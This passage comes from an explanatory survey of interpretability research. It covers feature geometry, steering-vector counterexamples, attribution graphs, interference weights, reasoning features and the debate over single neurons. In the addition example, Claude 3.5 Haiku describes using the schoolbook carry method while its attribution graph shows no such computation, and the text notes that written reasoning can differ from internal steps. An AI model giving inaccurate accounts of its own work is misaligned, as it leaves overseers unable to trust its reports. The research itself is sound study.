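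Attention heads compare the character count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset. The dot product of the two points is then highest when the counts differ by exactly that offset. A head with an offset of 8, for example, would respond most strongly at character 72 of an 80-character line. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left, which the model combines with its prediction of the next word to determine whether the word will fit. This comparison would not work if a count were stored as the length of a single vector, because the dot product would grow with the count and could not peak at a particular difference.

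Each dictionary latent responds to a range of counts, so the latents divide the curve into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. The latents describe the curve correctly but in fragments. The heads rotate the whole curve at once, and we would have to list which ranges of one count match which ranges of the other to describe this rotation in terms of latents.

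The number of pieces depends on the dictionary. Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly. The geometry explains why. Four latents, two along the axes and two opposite them, can reconstruct every point exactly. But most points need two active latents, and for a circle of radius one their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With n evenly spaced latents, the average is

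(n/π) · tan(π/n)

which is 1.03 for 10 latents and 1.0003 for 100. The L1 penalty therefore keeps falling as the latents become more specific, although the circle contains nothing new to find.

These extra latents take places in the dictionary that could go to rarer features. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.2, the circle is active on 1% of tokens, and all other features have a strength of 1. An eleventh latent on the circle then lowers the loss about as much as a new latent for a feature that occurs once in 70,000 tokens. If a dictionary is large enough to include rarer features than that, dividing the circle further first would lower the loss more. But the benefit shrinks quickly, and once the circle has 100 latents, the next one lowers the loss only as much as a latent for a feature that occurs once in about 70 million tokens. A single circle therefore can't fill a large dictionary, but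 a surface with more dimensions takes many more latents to cover equally finely. This is one way feature splitting can continue as dictionaries grow, even after they capture everything the model represents in that part of its activation space.

Probabilities are another example of a continuous feature. Suppose a hidden process is always in one of three states and produces a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities, called a belief state, after every token. The probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. For some processes, the belief states the observer can reach form a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the tokens of such a process. They found a linear projection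 of its final residual stream that closely matched the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when the prediction error was lower.

This model was trained on artificial data from a known process, so the result shows more about what transformers can learn than about what language models contain. A 2026 follow-up by Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues, *The Shape of Beliefs*, looks for similar geometry in how language models represent probabilities. Gupta and colleagues list it among studies in which interventions that follow the geometry systematically change a model's behaviour. Like temperature and volume in Bushnaq's example, belief states always have a value, so sparse dictionaries are poorly suited to them.

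The idea of a feature needs amending to cover counts and belief states. A variable may consist of several numbers, and researchers may have to study its latents as a group, as Engels and colleagues did. But researchers can still read the variable with a linear map, and its vector can still add to those of other features. A representation in which a vector's meaning depends on its length would be a more serious problem.

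### When length changes the meaning

Some small networks learn such a representation. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read tokens one at a time and store their memory as a single list of numbers. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size tested reached at least 95% accuracy.

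The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and used its length to record its position in the sequence. Suppose the first position has length 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence B, A, B is then

B + 0.1A + 0.01B = 1.01B + 0.1A

The network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, B, and receives it back as its next input. It then subtracts B, which leaves 0.1A + 0.01B, so A is now the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The vectors add up, but a longer vector means an earlier position, not a more intense feature.

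The team tested three possible formats by editing a symbol in the memory and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The table shows how often this worked for networks with different numbers of hidden units:

| Assumed format | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
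| Shared directions, with length for position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edits worked. When the team stopped the edits from learning how length changes with position, accuracy in the 64-unit network fell from 87% to 21%. Ordinary probes, including nonlinear ones, also failed to read the whole sequence from these networks at once. The onion edits also worked in the largest networks, where each position has its own dimensions, so a successful edit does not by itself show which format a network uses.

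This is a counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it may be a special case. A network with 64 units has little room for the roughly 300 combinations of symbol and position, while the onion representation needs only 30 directions. This representation also works only if the network reads its memory in order. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, though they note that language models must also fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

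Any network with nonlinearities can in principle respond differently to different lengths of the same vector. In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Conjecture, argued from this that the basic unit should be a region of activation space instead of a direction. Each ReLU neuron divides the space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into a vast number of regions called polytopes, and within each polytope the network computes a single linear function. Lengthening a vector can move it into another polytope, where the network processes it differently. For example, three neurons that read the same direction can together detect one particular length, s:

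ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

This is zero when s is below 1 or above 3, and highest at s = 2. Black and colleagues found that groups of nearby activations in GPT-2 and a vision model mostly had a single meaning, but most of the directions they tested did too. They also conceded that polytopes are much harder to reason about.

### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, the computer scientist John Hewitt of Columbia University reported direct violations of both tenets in widely used language models. For the note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, he trained one steering vector v together with four numbers, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the model's activations steered it towards one task only, adding α₂v towards a second, and so on for all four. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. If length represented only intensity, a longer vector should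 have produced more of the same behaviour.

Hewitt then trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, while their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes ordinary interference between overlapping directions, in which steering one concept also affects others. Hewitt's result goes further, because a third behaviour replaced the original two.

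An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, which could exploit any nonlinearity that gives the desired result. The vectors might therefore have nothing to do with the features a model uses to process ordinary text. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider the alternatives more natural. Researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, but an average in a high-dimensional space is also odd, and trained vectors steer better. Hewitt invites critics to offer a precise definition of naturalness that rules out the counterexamples, and accepts that one may exist.

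Other work from 2026 suggests that this will be hard, because the supposedly natural candidates don't match each other. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The matching latent was among a vector's top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, whichever of the four steering methods and five layers was used. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that vectors that make a model perform a task often can't be decoded into the relevant output tokens, although an influential version of the linear representation hypothesis predicts that reading and steering will agree.

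Still, disagreement among the other methods doesn't show that Hewitt's vectors are part of the model's own computation. Showing that would require finding ordinary text on which the model produces the same direction at several lengths and treats each length as a different concept. Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments showed that an intervention can change behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Gupta and colleagues' weekday results come from the model's own responses to text, and both tenets held fairly well there.

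*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, also suggests that addition approximates ordinary activations well. Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then predicted its reconstruction error using a weighted sum of the latents' activations and a second term for interactions between pairs of latents. Together the two terms reduced the error by 23%, and the weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of the correction. But small interactions can still affect the model's predictions. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the interaction term alone achieved about 16.5% of the total improvement in matching those predictions.

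Hewitt questions whether researchers can assume that directions behave linearly, not whether some do. As recently as September 2026, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* stated that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the linear view. Most of that work shows that particular directions have the expected effects at the strengths tested, which doesn't establish their effects at other strengths. The Golden Gate Bridge latent still produced talk of the bridge at ten times its highest normal value, but a nonlinear network doesn't guarantee that other latents will behave the same way. A latent's effect within its normal range is better evidence of what it represents in the model than its effect at higher values.

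## Can graphs of features show how a model reasons?

A dictionary describes what a model represents at one point in its computation, but an account of reasoning must also explain how the model gets from one step to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a method for tracing those steps in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which latents influenced other latents and the output for a single prompt. If latents are the variables a model computes with, researchers should be able to use these graphs to predict what happens when they change one of the steps.

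### Building the graph

SAE latents are awkward to connect in a graph because an MLP layer's nonlinearity lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next, so the effect of one latent depends on what else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, so their latents replace the layer's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If a_k lists the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and W_kℓ holds the directions they write at layer ℓ, the predicted output of MLP layer ℓ is

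ŷ_ℓ = W_1ℓ a_1 + W_2ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓℓ a_ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because a model often strengthens one concept over several layers and a single latent can represent the whole chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced this path to latents in the first layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token.

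Building and testing a graph then takes seven steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and keep its attention layers. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and correct each predicted MLP output by adding whatever the transcoder missed. The graph shows these corrections as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves.
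3. Freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run.
4. Calculate how much each token, latent and error node contributed to each later latent and to the output.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that had little influence on the output.
6. Group latents that play similar roles, and label the groups.
7. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

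After step 3, the corrected model gives exactly the original output, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that one input. The only nonlinearity left is each latent's threshold, so step 4 only requires multiplying and adding. Latent s's contribution to latent t is the activation of s times a fixed weight. This weight sums all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The contributions to t add up exactly to its input.

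Pruning also has to count indirect influence. Suppose the output node gets 60% of its input from a latent and 40% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error node. The word's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and error nodes account for the other 70%. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so people still have to group them.

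### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model reaches the answer "Austin" both through an intermediate step and by a shortcut. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. These two paths meet at latents that promote "Austin". A weaker shortcut runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

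The researchers chose the groups and labels before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" groups but barely affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the "capital" group reduced the activity of the "say a capital" group but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" group directly, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

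They then swapped the middle step from Texas to California. They identified a group of latents for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damaging any important part of a model can spoil its answer. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". However, some replacements that were not US states had to be activated much more strongly, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they fit less naturally into the circuit.

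The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model. It holds the edited activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

The experiment supports the claim that the model computes a variable for the state and uses it to find the capital. It is weaker evidence that latents are that variable, because the researchers edited groups of latents they had assembled by hand. The result would be the same if the model stored states as points in a high-dimensional space and each latent covered one region of it.

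### Adding and rhyming

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out the last digit, using latents that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But when they suppressed the final 9, it answered 91, rather than the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6.

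The last-digit latents act like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Suppose a single latent detected sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be g(a) + h(b), where g(a) and h(b) are the contributions of the first and second numbers, and it would fire if that input exceeded a threshold. For it to fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) must both exceed the threshold. But these two totals add up to the same amount as g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4), so at least one of those must exceed it too. The latent would therefore wrongly fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same constraint applies to ordinary neurons.

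When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method.

One latent for "6 plus 9" also fired in places that don't look like arithmetic, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, in this case 1995. Replacing the latent with one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction to 1998. This is some of the best evidence that a latent can correspond to a reusable step, since the role researchers found for it in one setting correctly predicted its effect in another.

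The third well-known case concerns a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line in "rabbit", and latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the team activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

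Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the relevant latents. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes later work by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen that explicitly sets two conditions for planning. The model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must causally affect the word. The successful rhyming experiments meet both conditions.

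### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even the published cases explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

The uncorrected replacement model is a stricter test of how much the transcoder captures. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best version matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. In the corrected graphs, error nodes can still hide the key part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in jumbled capitals and misspellings, but nearly all the nodes at the jumbled words were error nodes,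 so the team could not trace where the refusal began.

Graphs also normally omit inactive latents, although the fact that a latent is inactive can matter. The model has "can't answer" latents, which latents for familiar names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" latents are off. The team found these latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, which requires some idea of what to look for.

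Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer transcoder didn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of edits in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer after an edit, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries made the sizes of the effects differ more. The graphs were still informative about the original model, with a correlation of 0.72 between one latent's predicted influence on another and the effect of removing the first latent from the original model.

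The method's successes may not come from using latents as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues got better graphs from transcoders than from neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found no such advantage for TopK transcoders at practical levels of sparsity.

Individual latents were often too specific for the explanations the researchers wanted. They collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that promoted the word in all of them. They found none that was active on every prompt, and latents in larger transcoders tended to be less general. A group labelled "say during" may therefore contain different latents on different prompts.

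### Explaining attention

Freezing the attention patterns means the graph can't show why the model attended to particular tokens. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph attributes the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show why the model retrieved that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options.

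Anthropic addressed much of this in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the score that measures how well a head's query matches a key. If the residual stream at the query's position is a sum of latents with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ, and at the key's position a sum with activations bⱼ and directions uⱼ, the score is the sum over all pairs of

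aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · W uⱼ)

plus terms for the biases and the reconstruction errors. W is a matrix that belongs to the head. With 100 latents active at each position, a score breaks down into 10,000 pairs, which researchers can sort by size. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads paired latents at the second "Aunt" with latents for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the team suppressed the aunt-and-uncle latents as keys in these heads, the model gave generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The team had to edit 3% to 10% of all heads for this, probably because other heads compensate when only a few change. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to latents that mark a correct answer. The team confirmed this by suppressing those latents on option B and activating them on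 another option.

These explanations have two drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on every layer's residual stream, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear. The method also explains only the score a head gives to one position, but the amount of attention that position gets depends on the scores at every other position too. Researchers still have to look for important competitors by hand.

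Other approaches change the model or the units. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of the influence between latents. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into interpretable parts with a few dimensions each, without changing the model. A unit in their analysis can therefore be a small subspace instead of a single direction.

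### From one prompt to the whole model

Each graph explains one number on one prompt, usually the score of a single next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies the same method to a probe's score, which is also a single number. A graph for a prompt about Dallas doesn't show how the model finds the capital of France, or whether it takes the same steps when someone rewords the Dallas question.

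A general account would describe the connections between latents across all prompts. The transcoder seems to provide these, because the direct connection from one latent to a later one has a fixed strength, called a virtual weight. This is the dot product of the first latent's output weights and the second's input weights. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at latents active on two-digit addition problems and could interpret most of the connections between them. For example, latents for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both feed into a latent for numbers ending in 5.

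Superposition makes connections across the whole dictionary hard to interpret. Millions of latents share a few thousand dimensions, so nearly every pair has some connection, including latents that are never active together. Suppose a latent has a real connection of strength 0.05, and 10 million other latents have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. About 14,000 of the chance overlaps will be larger than 0.05. The real connection would be hard to distinguish from these interference weights, which are connections that do nothing useful or even make the model worse.

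One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two latents are active together. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also discards important ones when one latent reliably prevents another from firing.

In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic studied the problem in a model small enough to measure it directly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The team replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. There were about 331 million of these weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model.

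The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "IN" comes before the final "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the prediction, it made the prediction worse, though other parts of the model normally overrode it.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Large weights were often ineffective. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

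Far too many weights still remained to read. Nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, which implies well over 100 million in the whole model. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is about 8 million, nearly three times the size of the original model. The team suspects that better ways of ranking weights would not help much, and that a different set of units might give a sparser description. The transcoder contained some polysemantic latents, so the result doesn't rule out features as those units. But it shows that replacing neurons with mostly interpretable latents isn't enough to make even a one-layer model's connections readable.

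### Does a task have its own circuit?

Researchers can also look for general mechanisms by comparing circuits across many examples of a task. A circuit that captures a general mechanism should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter on each example, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both properties.

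They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the most estimated influence on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half its examples. They did this for attention heads and whole MLP layers, and again for single neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, they also tested SAE latents:

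| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The last column compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other tasks' circuits, as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. The large components were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neurons and latents. The one clear advantage of latents was their smaller circuits, which contained about 226 units on average, compared with 2,242 for neurons. Latents were also slightly more consistent than neurons, but most of that difference came from addition. Using dictionaries four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested.

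Consistency can be low even when a model solves every example the same way. A model that always goes from city to state to capital will use latents for Texas on one prompt and for California on another. Li and Subramani found something similar in a task where the model must supply the correct one of two names. Removing the 256 latents shared across examples left its accuracy at 100%, but removing the latents selected for each example made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. The shared latents seemed to encode the sentence's template, while the latents that determined the answer varied with the names.

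A model's general method may be a pattern of relations among latents, which a list of the latents alone would leave out. The circuit researchers find also depends on the attribution method they choose. Two standard methods gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23% for large components and 16% for neurons, so it is hard to treat either circuit as the one the model uses.

### Reasoning or cue words?

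Some researchers have looked for latents that represent reasoning. They typically compare a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on ordinary text, and choose the latents that differ most. But worked solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so these latents may respond to the wording rather than to the reasoning.

A sparsity penalty can favour features that track wording. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse activations with two parts: a wording cue that always lies along one direction, and other content that varies over many. Suppose each part has a typical length of 1 and the varied part is spread over 100 directions, so that its component along each is typically about 0.1. With the L1 penalty weight of 0.2 used in earlier examples, the best sparse description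 shrinks every component by 0.1 and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps 81% of its squared length, while the varied part keeps only about 15%. With 1,000 directions, the varied part almost disappears.

Ma and colleagues tested latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the words that most activate each latent into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became significantly more active, including those that responded only weakly. In the 14 combinations for their main models, 23% to 66% responded strongly.

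They then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded. For each latent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what it detected, wrote text that should activate it but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid activating it. None of the 248 consistently tracked reasoning. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, or to formal openings such as "We are given".

This is good evidence against labelling a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on worked solutions, but much weaker evidence against the idea that latents serve as steps in reasoning. To pass the tests, a single latent must fire on every kind of reasoning regardless of wording, and a model may not need such a latent. The Texas latents would fail because they respond to a subject, yet they took part in a two-step inference. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that many latents together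 represent reasoning.

### From tokens to sentences

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Each attribution graph covers one token, so fully explaining a 5,000-token solution would take 5,000 graphs, and people need considerable time to understand even one. The graphs would also be hard to join. Much of the information used late in a solution is in the text the model has already written, so it is often important to identify which earlier passage the model used, and that depends on attention.

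Researchers can also treat each sentence of a model's written reasoning as the unit, instead of features. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues cut off a model's solution just before a sentence and had the model continue from there many times. They compared the final answers from continuations that began with a sentence of the same meaning to those from continuations that began with a different one. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second were correct, the sentence would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. Sentences in which the model set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to affect the answer more than those in which it carried out calculations.

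The team also used the model's internals to trace links between sentences. Some attention heads focused on a few earlier sentences, and by blocking attention to a sentence, the team could see which later ones depended on it.

Changing a sentence doesn't put the model's activations into an artificial state, as editing latents does, because the model reads the new text in the ordinary way. But the result shows only that the sentence matters, not how the model produced it or what it computed from it. The written steps can also differ from the internal ones, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in an addition problem.

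## Are single neurons a good unit after all?

Dictionaries and attribution graphs replace a model's neurons with trained units, so researchers study an approximation of the model. They accepted this drawback because single neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence against neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. By the end of November, several other groups had published experiments and arguments on both sides.

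People in this debate often conflate three claims about neurons. The first is that they are sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matter for any one input. The second is that they are describable, meaning that a short text can predict when a neuron fires and what it does. The third and most ambitious is that these descriptions are enough to explain how the model behaves. The claims are distinct because a neuron that is almost always off can still respond to unrelated things, and someone who understands each neuron may still not know what a thousand of them compute together.

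### The cat, the car and the dogs

The founding evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the standard test case for early interpretability researchers. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, gives the usual interpretation that cats and cars have no relevant property in common, and that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car should also activate it.

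The other famous example was a circuit that Chris Olah and Cammarata found in 2019 and published with colleagues in the 2020 article *Zoom In*. A signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing the car signal this way. If a car activates several dog neurons in a combination that no dog produces, a later neuron could detect that combination and recover the car signal. This was the original illustration of superposition. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron detects the combination, so the network isn't storing anything there. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

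InceptionV1's last layer was a bigger problem, because almost none of its neurons had an obvious meaning. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with the kind of changes later architectures use to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

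Elhage and colleagues cited the polysemantic later layers of a vision model as indirect evidence for superposition. If a better architecture removes the polysemanticity without adding neurons or changing the images, a shortage of neurons was probably not the main cause. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The superposition hypothesis suggests that neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated things. Instead, they covered coarser concepts. For example, a smaller network had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for specific kinds.

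This is good evidence about image classifiers, but language models may differ. Superposition is useful only when features are rare, and a language model must represent far rarer things than an image classifier does. The neuron closest to Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script responded to several non-English languages. This fits Cammarata's account, since "non-English" is a coarse concept. But the latent was specific to Arabic script, so the layer carried finer information than any one neuron did.

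### One main job

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which again gave messy later layers, and followed the least readable neurons through training. These neurons also spread from what they first detected to related things.

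Under superposition, a network may combine any features that don't interfere with each other, so we learn almost nothing about their meaning from the grouping. Under recursive generalization, each feature a neuron adds is related to something it already detected. But people can find a link between almost any two things after the fact. Watching a neuron during training reduces this risk, because the intermediate steps have to appear in a sensible order. A blind comparison would reduce it further by checking whether raters find the links within real neurons more convincing than those within random groups of features.

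For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count neuron "poles" instead of neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two quantities together:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the residual stream, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the activation's sign, so the neuron adds either a positive or a negative multiple of its output weights to the stream. Each sign is one pole, and the two poles can have different meanings.

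Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

These figures depend heavily on how the auditor treats weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Imperfect auditing tools can also make a neuron look worse than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata considers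 the score a rough guide and warns against relying on its precise value. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

We also can't compare the 90% directly with the earlier finding that GPT-4 could explain fewer than 2% of GPT-2's neurons. Having one main job is an easier standard for a neuron to meet than having a description that captures most of the variation in its activation, and the new audits use better tools on a newer model.

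### Circuits made of neurons

Experiments on circuits had challenged the case against neurons before Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a circuit made of neurons has to be larger than one made of SAE latents. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb has to be plural. They paired each sentence with a version that needs the other verb form, such as "The athlete that the manager". The score m was the model's output for the correct verb form minus its output for the other form.

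The team ranked units by their estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences and took the top k as the circuit. They then set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measured the score on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

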